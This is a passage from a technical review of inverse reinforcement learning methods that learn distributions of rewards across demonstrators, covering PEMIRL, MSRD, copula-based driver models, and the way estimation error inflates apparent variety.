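The algorithm stops when the largest relative change in any parameter, |φₜ − φₜ₋₁| / (|φₜ| + δ), stays below a threshold for three rounds in a row. The small constant δ prevents division by zero. The rule requires three rounds because, with random samples, two successive fits can agree by chance. Doubling N reduces this noise but soon requires a lot of computation. The tenth round has 5,120 weight vectors and more than 100,000 gradient steps, each of which needs the features expected under the current weights.

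The subsets are meant to compensate for demonstrations that may not be representative. Ju gives the example of a driver whose recordings encode a personal driving style and may not reflect the true rewards of the environment. The subsets are supposed to average out this style as a distortion, whereas a model of how people differ would need to learn it.

### The objectworld test

Ju tested the method in objectworld, a grid scattered with objects that each have an inner and an outer colour. A square is worth 1 if it lies within three steps of an object with a red outer colour and within two steps of one with a blue outer colour. It is worth −1 if only the first condition holds, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees only distances to the nearest object of each kind, and no weighted sum of these distances can reproduce the rule exactly. The grid was 10 × 10, with 25 objects and two colours. The agent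 moved in a random direction 30 percent of the time, and the 20 demonstrations came from an optimal policy.

The test measured how much value an agent would lose by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. For Ju's method, the test used the mean of the learned distribution as the learned reward.

| | Maximum entropy, one reward | Ju's method, mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 48.9 | 33.7 |
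| Neural network | 31.1 | 11.3 |

Ju's method did better in both rows, but the size of the losses is hard to interpret. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the values of two policies from any one starting square can differ by at most 20. The reported figures must be totals over several squares, combined in a way the stated definition omits. They also appear to come from a single randomly generated grid.

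Ju attributes the improvement to random sampling, which lets the search escape from local optima. That may be right for the neural network, but it can't explain the first row. With a weighted sum of features, the maximum-entropy likelihood has no local peaks below its global maximum, and Ju calls the problem convex when describing the gradient step. Averaging many partly optimised fits may instead have helped by discouraging extreme weights when as many as 40 weights have to be estimated from 20 demonstrations. If so, a penalty on large weights would give ordinary maximum entropy the same benefit.

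In other experiments that varied the data, the loss fell with more demonstrations, with longer ones, and as ε rose from 0.65 to 0.95. The last result counts against the subsets, since a higher ε makes them more alike and the method did best when they differed least.

A further experiment looked for alternative solutions by drawing weights from the learned distribution and keeping each draw that was far enough from those already kept and had a loss of value below a threshold. The kept rewards looked different and had losses of about 10.2. But computing the loss requires the true reward, which is unknown in real applications. Because the filter keeps only good rewards, the results show that the distribution contains some, but they are little evidence of how good a typical draw is. The distance requirement is also weak, because doubling all the weights moves them far away without changing which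 policy is optimal. A usable filter would have to rely on something observable, such as how well each reward predicts demonstrations that the learner has not seen.

### Where the spread comes from

With 20 demonstrations and ε = 0.95, a subset can leave out at most one demonstration. There are 21 such subsets, and any two of them share at least 18 demonstrations. Subsets this similar would have produced similar fits even if the demonstrators had disagreed. Suppose that ten demonstrators had an ideal weight of 1 and ten had an ideal weight of 3, and that fitting a subset returned the average. Every fit would then be about 1.95, 2 or 2.05, a range of only 0.1, even though the true weights differ by 2.

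Incomplete optimisation is another source of spread that has nothing to do with demonstrators. If the log-likelihood of every subset is a parabola with curvature 1, then 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 move a weight vector 18 percent of the way to the best value for its subset. When the whole cycle is repeated with many samples and a single Gaussian, the variance settles at 10 percent of the variance between the subsets' best values. With curvature 10, it settles at 78 percent. A different learning rate would therefore give a different fitted distribution of rewards from the same data.

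The other source of spread is ambiguity in the demonstrations. Where the likelihood is flat, the gradient is zero and the weights stay where they were drawn, so the refitted mixture reproduces the spread of the random starting mixture, apart from sampling error. A wide spread in such a direction correctly suggests that the demonstrations don't determine the weight, but its width depends on the initialisation. Ju reports variances of up to 5.53 per coordinate for the linear version and 1.36 for the neural one. These variances can't reflect differences between demonstrators, because all the demonstrations came from a single policy.

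The procedure also differs from Monte Carlo EM in the step that most affects the spread. Monte Carlo EM samples weights in proportion to how well they explain a demonstration, whereas Ju samples from the current mixture and then moves the samples uphill. The convergence proofs Ju cites for Monte Carlo EM therefore don't apply without further argument.

### Is the problem well-posed?

Ju says that replacing a single reward with a distribution makes the problem well-posed, but gives no proof. A problem is usually called well-posed if a solution exists, is unique and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Ju's objective has problems with existence and uniqueness.

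Let F(θ) be the average of p(O | θ) over the permitted subsets. Exchanging the order of averaging turns the objective into ∫ F(θ) dG(θ), the average of F over the population. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so the objective, taken literally, favours a G with no spread, which puts all its probability on the θ with the highest F. A Gaussian with positive variance can always score higher by narrowing around that θ, so the family that Ju fits generally has no best member. If two rewards explain the data equally well, every way of dividing the probability between them scores the same, so the ambiguity between rewards remains as an ambiguity between distributions.

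The marginal likelihood L(G) behaves differently because it multiplies the demonstrators' averages together. Suppose demonstration A has probability 0.6 under θ₁ and 0.01 under θ₂, while demonstration B has probability 0.01 under θ₁ and 0.5 under θ₂.

| Share of the population with θ₁ | Product of the two averages | Mean of the two averages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.006 | 0.305 |
| 50% | 0.078 | 0.280 |
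| 0% | 0.005 | 0.255 |

The product is highest when the population is split almost evenly, because B is nearly impossible in a population without θ₂. The mean, which is Ju's objective with one demonstration per subset, is highest when everyone has θ₁. Maximising the product and sampling each demonstrator's weights, as in Monte Carlo EM, would repair the method. The result would still not be unique when different populations predict the same behaviour, but its spread would then estimate differences between demonstrators.

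### Letting a code select the reward

A Gaussian mixture over weights becomes unwieldy when the reward is a neural network with thousands of parameters. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) instead places the distribution over a code m, a short list of numbers that represents whatever differs between demonstrations. Its method, PEMIRL, uses one reward network, r(s, a, m), for all demonstrations, and an inference network, q(m | ξ), that maps a demonstration ξ to a distribution over its code. The demonstrations carry no labels, so the two networks must learn jointly what the code represents.

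PEMIRL builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which avoids computing Z by training a policy alongside the reward. A classifier estimates the probability that a state and action came from a demonstration and not from the policy, using the formula

D = exp r(s, a) / (exp r(s, a) + π(a | s)).

Training the classifier D changes only r. The policy is then trained to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to r − log π. This is the reward plus a bonus for randomness, so a fully trained policy matches the maximum-entropy model. In PEMIRL, both the reward and the policy take the code as input.

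Without further pressure, the reward network could ignore m and learn one average reward. Yu and colleagues therefore combine three aims. The trajectories that the reward predicts for each code should match the demonstrations with that code. The code and the trajectory should have high mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other. And q(m | ξ) should be close to the true posterior p(m | ξ), which is unknown. When the mutual information and the accuracy of q have equal weight, the unknown posterior cancels. Subtracting the mutual information contributes log p(m) − log p(m | ξ), the penalty for an inaccurate q contributes log p(m | ξ) − log q(m | ξ), and their sum is log p(m) − log q(m | ξ). The first part does not depend on the networks, so the objective is to maximise

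−E[KL(p_E(ξ | m) ‖ p(ξ | m))] + E[log q(m | ξ)].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of predicted trajectories is from the expert's, p_E. The second term is high when the inference network can recover the code from a trajectory that the reward produced. Its gradient raises the reward along trajectories whose code the network can recover and lowers it along the others. In the experiments this term had a weight of 0.1.

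Drawing a demonstration ξ at random and then a code m from q(m | ξ) gives an approximate sample from p(m), much as pooling samples does in Monte Carlo EM. The reward network maps each code to a reward function, so the sampled codes also give an approximate population distribution over rewards. For a new demonstrator, the inference network infers a code from a single demonstration, and an agent can then train on the corresponding reward function.

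### How well PEMIRL transfers

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four simulated tasks, in which a point moves through a maze, a four-legged "ant" walks forwards or backwards, one robot arm sweeps an object to a target, and another pushes an object to a target. In three of the tasks the goal varied, with 100 goals for training and 30 new ones for testing. After one demonstration of a new goal, PEMIRL did about as well as two imitation methods that had the same kind of code but learned no usable reward.

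The difference appeared when the environment changed after the demonstration. The researchers moved the maze's barrier to the other side, and they shortened and disabled two of the ant's legs, so copying the demonstrated movements no longer worked. In the changed environments, they used each method's reward to train a new policy. For Meta-InfoGAIL, one of the two imitation methods, the reward was its classifier's output. Higher scores in the table are better.

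| | Maze | Maze, barrier moved | Ant | Ant, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert trained on the true reward | −5.2 | −5.4 | 969 | 331 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | −9.0 | 846 | 153 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.7 | −29.7 | 872 | −39 |
| AIRL, one reward for all | −18.2 | −29.1 | 128 | −76 |

PEMIRL's original policy also failed in the changed maze, scoring −28.9. Its advantage came from retraining with the learned reward, which took 5.4 million steps, compared with 4 million for the true reward. This is good evidence that the code selected something closer to a goal than to a habit of movement.

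The evidence for generalisation is weaker. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) wrote that the test goals were probably similar to some training goals, and that the ant needed no generalisation because it had only two directions to learn. The same reviewer doubted whether the mutual-information term was necessary, because using the code already helps a classifier do its job. An appendix to the paper tests this in the changed maze, where removing the term lowered the score from −14.1 to −39.2, worse than AIRL's score with no code.

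An experiment in the appendix also varied the length of the code. According to the paper, the true number of dimensions is three, but a code with one number scored −10.6, better than codes with three (−14.1) or five (−15.4). The method is thus fairly robust to a wrong length, and the length that performs best does not reliably indicate how many ways the demonstrators differ.

The mutual-information term creates a problem if the demonstrators are people. Suppose one driver alternates at random between two equally good routes. A reward that rates both routes equally explains this perfectly for every value of the code. But if the code has two equally common values and records which route the driver took, the mutual information rises from 0 to log 2 ≈ 0.69. A reward that rates the recorded route much higher then matches the demonstrations almost as well. Even if the term has a weight of only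 0.1, the objective scores two opposed rewards above the one true reward. Yu and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their demonstrators were trained agents with different goals, and those goals produced nearly all the important variation. With human drivers, the same training could make an indifferent driver appear to have two opposed preferences.

### A shared reward and an individual one

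PEMIRL's reward network is free to mix what demonstrators have in common with what sets them apart. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, separate the two. Tennis players all want to win, for example, but some rush to the net and others wait for the opponent's mistake. Their method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), writes the reward for strategy i as

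Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ,

where R₀ is the task reward that everyone shares, Sᵢ is a reward for playing in style i, and αᵢ is a weight set beforehand. Each part is a neural network. Unlike PEMIRL, MSRD has to be told which strategy produced each demonstration, and it returns one reward per strategy instead of a continuous distribution.

The sum R₀ + αᵢSᵢ doesn't determine its parts, since adding any function to R₀ and subtracting it from every αᵢSᵢ leaves the sum unchanged. MSRD resolves this by training each Rᵢ with AIRL and penalising the size of Sᵢ, so that R₀ captures what the strategies share. If an action is worth 5 under one strategy and 3 under another, a squared penalty with both α equal to 1 gives a shared value of 4 and individual values of +1 and −1. The shared part is therefore an average over the strategies in the data. Adding a third strategy that values the action at 5 would raise the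 shared value to 4.33, although the task had not changed. Similarly, if every recorded driver dislikes hard braking, MSRD treats that dislike as part of the task, even if it is only a preference the drivers share.

Chen and colleagues tested the split on a simulated pendulum with 20 strategies and on a one-legged hopping robot with two, hopping and crawling. The learned task reward had a correlation with the true one of 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for the hopper, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for a single AIRL reward. This is a large improvement, but the simulation suited MSRD because the strategies came from agents trained on the task reward plus a bonus for distinctive behaviour, the same kind of sum that MSRD assumes.

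The individual rewards were less accurate. On the pendulum, their average correlation with the true style bonuses was 0.78, compared with 0.64 when AIRL learned each strategy separately. The paper reports this difference as significant (one-tailed p = 0.043). A two-tailed test would give about 0.086, so the evidence that sharing improved the individual rewards is modest. For 16 of the 20 strategies, the individual reward was highest on that strategy's own trajectories.

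Ten students then taught a robot arm to play table tennis by moving it through three strokes: push, slice and topspin. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83 percent of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90 percent. The learned task reward averaged 1.48 for nine successful demonstrations and 1.28 for copies altered to show a missed return. This difference supports the shared part of the model. The experiment provides little information about personal preferences, because the researchers assigned the strokes and MSRD pooled the ten students' demonstrations by stroke instead of learning a separate reward for each student.

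Two methods from 2022 extend MSRD to demonstrations that arrive one after another. *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) imitates new demonstrations by combining strategies it has already learned. It reports average improvements of 77 percent in policy returns and 42 percent in log-likelihood on two control problems. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) keeps the shared and individual rewards but doesn't need strategy labels. It creates prototype strategies as demonstrations come in and infers how many strategies there are.

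### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends PEMIRL to large populations whose members affect one another, such as taxi drivers competing for passengers. A mean field game simplifies this by having each person respond to the distribution of the others, not to each individual. The method keeps PEMIRL's mutual-information objective but uses a discrete code, so it learns a set of types. In three simulated games with mixed rewards, its policies were closer to the experts' than those of two methods that assume a single reward.

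They also applied it to taxi pricing in part of Queens, New York, with a code that could take two values. At one setting of the price limit, average profit rose by 2.8 percent, or 13 cents per ride, while the number of passengers fell by 0.4 percent. These figures are weak evidence that drivers have two kinds of preference, because the taxi records supplied the passengers' demand and the researchers fixed the number of types in advance. They also measured profit with the type-dependent function that their model assumes, whereas the baseline policy had been optimised for a different function.

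*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports a less favourable result for PEMIRL. It compared ten methods on nine navigation and manipulation tasks, giving each method a few demonstrations of the target task and many of related tasks. PEMIRL succeeded in 11.0 percent of attempts on average, compared with 26.1 percent for AIRL trained on all the tasks and 35.9 percent for GAIL, an older imitation method. Liu and Zhang attribute PEMIRL's low success rate to the practice it needs across many tasks, which used up a fixed training budget. The test therefore shows that PEMIRL is an inefficient way to learn one new task, but does not show how good its rewards would be with more training.

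Their own method succeeded in 81.2 percent of attempts. A classifier receives a whole demonstration together with a state and action, and estimates whether the action fits the demonstrated task. A second network estimates how many steps away the agent is from states that the expert visited, and rewards it for getting closer. The classifier learns from pairs of demonstrations that the researchers have already sorted by task, whereas PEMIRL learns from unsorted demonstrations. This design makes it a strong method for acquiring a skill from few examples, but it has no distribution over codes, so it doesn't estimate how common each reward is.

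Other recent methods learn different kinds of distribution under similar names. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) learns a distribution over optimal action values and derives from it a posterior over rewards, whose spread measures the learner's uncertainty. It is the first Bayesian method to learn from raw pixels, demonstrated on two Atari games. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also uses a variational objective, derived in its appendix as an approximation to a posterior over rewards, but it interprets the resulting spread as randomness in the reward itself. Collecting more demonstrations would help show whether the method has learned a posterior or the reward's randomness, since only a posterior should narrow with more data.

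*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for the set of rewards compatible with several imperfect demonstrators, rather than a probability distribution. This avoids a spread that depends on a learning rate or starting point, but the set doesn't show how many people hold each reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* is closer to MSRD, treating prohibitions as shared and reward weights as individual. This makes the division easier to check, because a single demonstration can't refute an average but does refute a shared prohibition if the demonstrator enters a forbidden state.

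## Fitting a cost to each demonstration first, then a distribution to the costs

Learning a continuous distribution in one procedure requires considering many possible costs for every demonstration. An easier approach is to fit one ordinary cost to each demonstration, or to each group of similar demonstrations, and then fit a distribution to those costs. Any single-cost method works for the first stage, and the second is a standard problem in statistics. Two studies of driving use this approach. The main drawback is that the second stage treats the fitted costs as the true ones.

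### Sorting trajectories by their features

Sun and colleagues first compute the features f(ξ) of every trajectory, which makes each trajectory a point in a space with one axis per feature. They assume that trajectories close together in this space come from similar costs, and they build two methods on that assumption.

The first method fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the points, assigns each trajectory to its most probable cluster, and fits one θ per cluster with Levine and Koltun's quadratic approximation. For a new driver, it uses the θ of the cluster that best matches the driver's features. The clustering runs expectation-maximization on the features alone, so the fitted costs are never used to reassign trajectories, unlike in the mixtures of costs described earlier. Because the Gaussians describe the spread of features, the distribution over costs is only a set of K values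 of θ, each with a weight.

The second method fits a separate θ to every training trajectory. For a new driver, it finds the k training trajectories with the most similar features and averages their θs, weighting each by the inverse of its distance from the new driver's features. Both methods then predict that the driver will take the lowest-cost trajectory under the chosen θ, and they replan at every time step.

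The assumption works best when drivers face similar situations. In the car-following example, a driver with weights (1, 1, 1) scores (8, 4, 2) when braking firmly behind a slowing car, and (0, 0, 0) when cruising at the target gap behind a steady one. Clustering would separate these two recordings although both come from the same cost function. Sun and colleagues limit the problem by choosing trajectories with little interaction between cars.

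Another difficulty is that the published formula averages neighbours' weights without putting them on a common scale. For example, two drivers with weights (1, 3) and (30, 10) have exactly opposite priorities. Rescaling each pair to sum to one before averaging gives (0.5, 0.5), which describes a balanced driver. Without rescaling, the average is (15.5, 6.5), which describes priorities close to the second driver's. Under the maximum-entropy likelihood, more consistent driving leads to larger weights, so the unscaled average favours the priorities of consistent drivers.

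### A simulation and two roundabouts

Sun and colleagues first tested the methods on a simulated point mass that had to track a reference state. The cost function weighted squared deviation from the reference and squared control effort, so the ratio of the two weights described each agent's preferences. They drew the ratios from two Gaussians, one with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and the other with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1. They used 1,800 of the 2,000 trajectories for training and the other 200 for testing.

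The real data were 270 trajectories from roundabouts in Germany and the United States, 210 for training and 60 for testing. The cost had three features, each averaged over the trajectory: the squared difference from a desired speed, the squared acceleration, and the squared jerk (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes). The desired speed depended on the curvature of the road. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual trajectories.

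| | Single cost | One cost per group | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.056 m | 0.0098 m (2 groups) | 0.0032 m (k = 1) |
| Roundabouts | 9.91 m | 8.67 m (3 groups) | 6.46 m (k = 19) |

In the simulation, using the nearest neighbour reduced the error by 94 percent. The conditions were close to ideal, since every trajectory was exactly optimal and the cost had only one unknown ratio. With 1,800 stored trajectories, the nearest one usually had almost the same ratio as the new one. Using more neighbours included less similar agents and made the predictions worse.

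On the roundabouts, the error fell as k increased, and 19 neighbours, or 9 percent of the training set, gave the best result. Sun and colleagues attribute this to noisy, sparse real data. Averaging k equally weighted costs with independent errors divides the error variance by k, which is worth doing even if some neighbours have rather different preferences. The simulated costs had hardly any error to average out. The benefit of averaging 19 neighbours suggests that a cost fitted to a single real trajectory is unreliable, which matters when interpreting the spread of such costs.

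The improvement from 9.91 to 6.46 metres is substantial but probably slightly overstated, because Sun and colleagues report k = 19 for having the lowest error and mention no separate data for choosing it. Grouping the trajectories reduced the error by only 13 percent, so three styles captured a modest part of the variety that was useful for prediction.

Ten students with a technical background in autonomous driving took part in two user studies. In the first, each watched 60 videos of trajectories generated from the three group costs and said whether the driver was tracking a desired speed, minimising acceleration or showing no preference. Their answers matched the groups well. This is evidence that the learned costs produce recognisably different driving, but the recorded drivers may not have had those preferences. Two of the answer choices were also features of the cost, which made agreement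 easier.

In the second study, the same students watched a real trajectory alongside two simulated ones, one from the single cost and one from a new method, and chose the better imitation. They made 60 comparisons for each new method and favoured the new methods. This supports the numerical results, although all the judgments came from the same ten people.

Sun and colleagues interpret the distribution as a range of driving styles. But if each driver passes the camera only once, we can't tell whether a driver usually drives that way or was in a hurry that day.

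### One driver, three seconds at a time

Ozkan and colleagues object that this approach represents each driver by a single deterministic cost. Their distribution describes how one driver's cost varies across three-second segments.

They first sort the segments into three driving conditions, using criteria including the time headway, roughly the gap divided by the driver's speed, and the inverse of the time to collision, which is large when the driver is closing in fast. Steady following means an average headway under 6 seconds and an inverse time to collision under 0.05 per second. Free motion means a longer headway, a gap of at least 35 metres, a speed of at least 5 metres per second and no closing in. Everything else counts as unsteady following.

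Each condition has its own features. Steady following uses the four squared measures listed in the first section. Unsteady following replaces the target gap with a minimum clearance of 5 metres, because drivers in congested traffic stay close to the car in front. Free motion leaves out the speed difference between the cars and measures the gap by e^(−gap), which penalises only short distances.

The algorithm next fits the weights. A fifth-degree polynomial describes the car's position during each second. The car's initial position, speed and acceleration fix three of its six coefficients, and the algorithm chooses the other three to minimise the cost. It starts every weight at 1 and updates the weights using the usual gradient, but with the features of the lowest-cost polynomials in place of the expected features, which introduces the bias described earlier.

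Some details of the fit affect what the spread of weights can mean:

- Each update moves the weight vector by a fixed distance, which starts at 0.2 and halves every five rounds. These distances add up to at most 2, so no weight can end below −1 or above 3, however strong the preference.
- In free motion, e^(−gap) is less than 10⁻¹⁵ at 35 metres. The search therefore has almost no reason to change the weight on the gap, and a distribution fitted to that weight would mostly describe its starting value of 1.
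- In steady following, the target gap depends on the driver's own average headway in the recording. A tailgater and a cautious driver can thus have the same weight on the gap. It measures how strictly they keep to their usual headway, and the headway itself is not part of the learned distribution.

### Fitting a copula to the weights

The first stage produces a list of weight vectors for each driving condition. Generating similar costs requires knowing which weights occur together. Suppose a driver's weights on acceleration and gap are (1, 1) in half the segments and (3, 3) in the other half. The ratio is always the same, so the driver always prefers the same trajectory. Sampling each weight separately would produce (1, 3) or (3, 1) half the time, and neither matches the driver's priorities in any segment.

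A copula describes how variables depend on each other, separately from how each one varies by itself. Ruppert (2011), in *Copulas*, a textbook chapter on the subject, begins by replacing each variable with its percentile. Let Fⱼ(θⱼ) be the probability that weight j is no larger than θⱼ. If the weights have continuous distributions, the percentiles uⱼ = Fⱼ(θⱼ) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever those distributions look like. The copula C is the joint distribution function of the percentiles, and by Sklar's theorem the joint distribution of the weights is

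F(θ₁, …, θ_d) = C(F₁(θ₁), …, F_d(θ_d)).

The corresponding densities multiply:

f(θ₁, …, θ_d) = c(u₁, …, u_d) × f₁(θ₁) × … × f_d(θ_d).

If the weights are independent, c equals 1 everywhere. Otherwise, c is above 1 for combinations of weights that occur more often than they would if the weights were independent, and below 1 for those that occur less often.

Ozkan and colleagues use a t-copula, which takes its dependence from the multivariate t-distribution. It has a correlation matrix and a degrees-of-freedom parameter ν, which controls how often extreme values occur together. For two weights with a correlation of 0.5 and ν = 4, Ruppert's formula gives a tail dependence of 25 percent. If one weight is above its qth percentile, the probability that the other is also above its own qth percentile approaches 25 percent as q approaches 100. Under a Gaussian copula with the same correlation, that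 probability approaches zero. The t-copula is therefore the better choice if a driver who is unusually sensitive to one thing is sometimes unusually sensitive to another. However, estimating how often this happens takes many segments, because extreme values are rare.

The method first estimates the distribution of each weight by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each fitted value and adds the bumps up. It then uses these distributions to convert the weights to percentiles, and fits the t-copula to the percentiles by maximum likelihood. To generate a new cost, the model draws a set of percentiles from the copula and converts them back to weights. Ruppert notes that fitting the individual distributions first avoids a large joint optimisation.

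Rank correlations can give starting values for the copula. Kendall's τ is the probability that two randomly chosen segments rank in the same order on both weights, minus the probability that they rank in opposite orders. For a t-copula, the correlation is sin(πτ/2). If two thirds of the pairs have the same order on both weights, τ is 1/3 and the correlation is 0.5.

Rescaling a variable, such as by measuring the gap in feet instead of metres, doesn't change the copula. But multiplying all the weights in a segment by a factor that differs between segments does, because it makes the weights rise and fall together, even though it has no effect on which trajectory is best. In the example with weights of (1, 1) and (3, 3), the weights are perfectly dependent although the driver's priorities never change. Dividing each weight vector by its length before fitting the copula would remove this source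 of dependence.

### Results for the simulator driver

Ozkan and colleagues randomly chose 25 of the driver's 30 runs of each of the nine scenarios for training and kept the other five for testing. They then generated 50 trajectories per scenario, drawing weights at random from the distribution for the current driving condition. They compared this method with a model from their earlier work that learns a single cost function for the driver.

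The average speed error was 1.43 metres per second with the distribution and 1.88 with the single cost, a reduction of 24 percent. The acceleration error was 27 percent lower with the distribution, at 0.56 metres per second squared compared with 0.77. Ozkan and colleagues attribute both reductions to the variety in the learned costs.

But the error for the distribution was the difference between the mean of the predicted trajectories and the mean of the recorded ones, and averaging removes most of the variation that the distribution is supposed to capture. Averaging many predictions can also reduce the error even if the driver's preferences don't vary, just as combining several forecasts often beats relying on one. The result is good evidence that the model predicts the driver's typical run better than the earlier model did, but a different test is needed to check whether it predicts the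 right amount of variation. The test runs also came from the same nine scenarios as the training runs, so they don't show how the model would do in unfamiliar traffic.

Ozkan and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to using the most likely trajectory in place of the expected features, and to the possibility that no weighted sum of their features makes the recorded driving optimal. *Distributed Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Human-Leading Heavy-Duty Truck Platoon* (2022) later applies the two-stage fit to a truck platoon that follows a human driver, and *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model* (2022) adds a distribution of planning horizons to it.

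### Estimation error looks like variety

Even if everyone has the same cost, separate fits will give different answers, because each uses a limited amount of noisy data. Boehm, Marsman and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of avoiding shortcuts in applying cognitive models*, derive the effect for psychological experiments. Suppose people's true values have variance τ² (here τ is a standard deviation, no longer Kendall's tau) and each person supplies K measurements with noise variance σ². If each person's estimate is the average of their measurements, then

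variance of the estimates = τ² + σ²/K.

The second term is estimation error, which shrinks as K grows but doesn't depend on the number of people. Recording more drivers for the same short time would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated variance.

If a group of identical people are indifferent between two options, the true cost difference is zero for everyone. When β = 1, this difference equals the log-odds of choosing option 1, log(p/(1 − p)). An estimate from n choices has a standard error of roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)), which is 1/√4 = 0.5 if each person makes 16 choices. An exact calculation, leaving out the rare people who pick the same option every time, gives a standard deviation of 0.54. About 21 percent of the group would pick one of the options at least 11 times and so appear to prefer it by odds of more than two to one. With 400 choices each, the standard deviation would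 fall to 0.1.

The spread of fitted costs in Sun and colleagues' study therefore combines differences between drivers, changes in each driver from trip to trip, and estimation error. In Ozkan and colleagues' study, it combines one driver's changes from segment to segment with estimation error. Neither study reports standard errors for the fitted weights, so there is no direct way to subtract the estimation error.

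The error is probably large when the algorithm fits three or four weights to a three-second segment. In *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, Zhang and Sun (2022) compared real drivers with a formula that predicts acceleration from speed, gap and the speed difference between the cars. The drivers' deviations from the formula stayed positively correlated for up to about five seconds, since a driver who brakes harder than the formula predicts tends to keep doing so. If the simulator driver deviated in a similar way, the 30 measurements in a three-second segment would give an estimate of the average deviation about as precise as one from 1.3 independent measurements.

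Estimation errors in different weights can also be correlated, which affects the copula. If two true weights vary independently, but their errors have the same variance as the weights and a correlation of 0.8, the estimates will have a correlation of 0.4. Zhang and Sun found strong correlations in their posteriors for individual drivers, for example between maximum acceleration and comfortable braking. These correlations describe uncertainty about one driver, but a two-stage fit would turn them into an apparent link between preferences.

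### Shrinking the estimates

The usual way to improve noisy individual estimates is shrinkage, which pulls each one towards the group mean μ. If x̄ is a person's own estimate, Boehm and colleagues give the shrunken estimate as

(τ² × x̄ + (σ²/K) × μ) / (τ² + σ²/K).

The less reliable x̄ is, the more weight the group mean gets. Suppose people's true cost differences have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, and 16 choices again give a standard error of 0.5. The person's own data and the group mean then count equally. Someone who picks option 1 in 12 of 16 choices has an estimated cost difference of 1.10, which shrinks to 0.55. The predicted probability that this person picks option 1 falls from 75 to 63 percent.

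Shrinkage gives better predictions for individuals, but the shrunken estimates are too similar to one another to describe the population. The next table continues the example. Its last column shows the gap between two groups, such as younger and older drivers, whose average cost differences are 0.5 apart, divided by the spread within each group.

| | Spread between people | Average squared error per person | Group difference relative to spread |
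|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Separate estimates | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Shrunken estimates | 0.35 | 0.125 | 1.41 |

Separate estimates make the groups look more alike than they are, and shrunken estimates make them look more distinct. Boehm and colleagues warn that statistical tests on separate estimates are therefore biased towards finding no difference, and tests on shrunken estimates towards finding one. The first mistake is common: of 100 recent papers in a psychology journal, 93 had several measurements per participant, and 74 of those 93 analysed only each participant's average.

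Estimation error also weakens the correlation between estimated cost weights and other measures, such as drivers' accident records. Halpern and Gureckis (2026), in *Getting blood from a stone*, discuss this problem in brain imaging, where researchers relate neural signals to parameters fitted to each person's behaviour. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the correlation between the estimates and the true values. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.71 with the true values, as in the example above, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35. Halpern and Gureckis recommend hierarchical models and point out that data from people who were never scanned can improve the estimates for those who were.

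Using 19 neighbours in the roundabout study is a local form of shrinkage, because it pulls a driver's cost towards the costs of similar drivers instead of towards everyone's. This explains how a method with unreliable individual fits could still predict better than the alternatives. But the smoothed costs don't describe the population any better, because averaging neighbours removes some real differences between drivers along with the errors.

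### Fitting the population and the individuals together

If the standard errors are known, one can estimate the population distribution G without using the shrunken estimates. Walters calls this deconvolution in *Empirical Bayes Methods*, a set of economics lecture slides. Each estimate equals a true value plus an error whose standard deviation is known, and one looks for the G that would produce the observed estimates. In the simplest case, one estimates the variance of G by subtracting the average error variance from the variance of the estimates. In the example, this gives 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which corresponds to the correct standard deviation of 0.5.

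The correction depends on accurate standard errors. If the analyst treats correlated measurements as independent and so halves the standard error, the estimated variance becomes 0.5 − 0.0625 = 0.4375, and the estimated spread is 0.66. When a cost has several weights, the correction also requires the correlations between the errors in those weights.

Joint fitting uses the original demonstrations, so it doesn't need the separate calculation. It can maximise the marginal likelihood L(G) or use the hierarchical Bayesian model described earlier. For the identical people with 16 choices each, the number of times a person picks option 1 has a variance of 4, the same as for 16 fair coin flips, so a joint fit would find little or no spread between them. If their cost differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance would be about 7, and a joint fit to enough people would detect the extra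 variance.

A joint fit takes more computation because it has to evaluate the likelihood of each demonstration under many weights, and every evaluation needs the normalizer Z or an approximation to it. The two-stage approach remains reasonable for long recordings with varied trade-offs, because its bias becomes negligible when each demonstration contains enough information. *Strengthening the Case for a Bayesian Approach to Car-following Model Calibration* (2019) uses a hierarchical model and predicts that separate fits will do badly for drivers with only one recording.

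Zhang and Sun compared joint and separate fits on 20 pairs of vehicles from German highways, each recorded for at least 50 seconds. Their formula has five parameters per driver, including a time headway and a desired speed. Fitting it poses the same statistical problem as fitting a cost function, although the formula isn't one. They tried three approaches: one set of parameters for all cars or all trucks, a separate set for each driver, and a hierarchical model.

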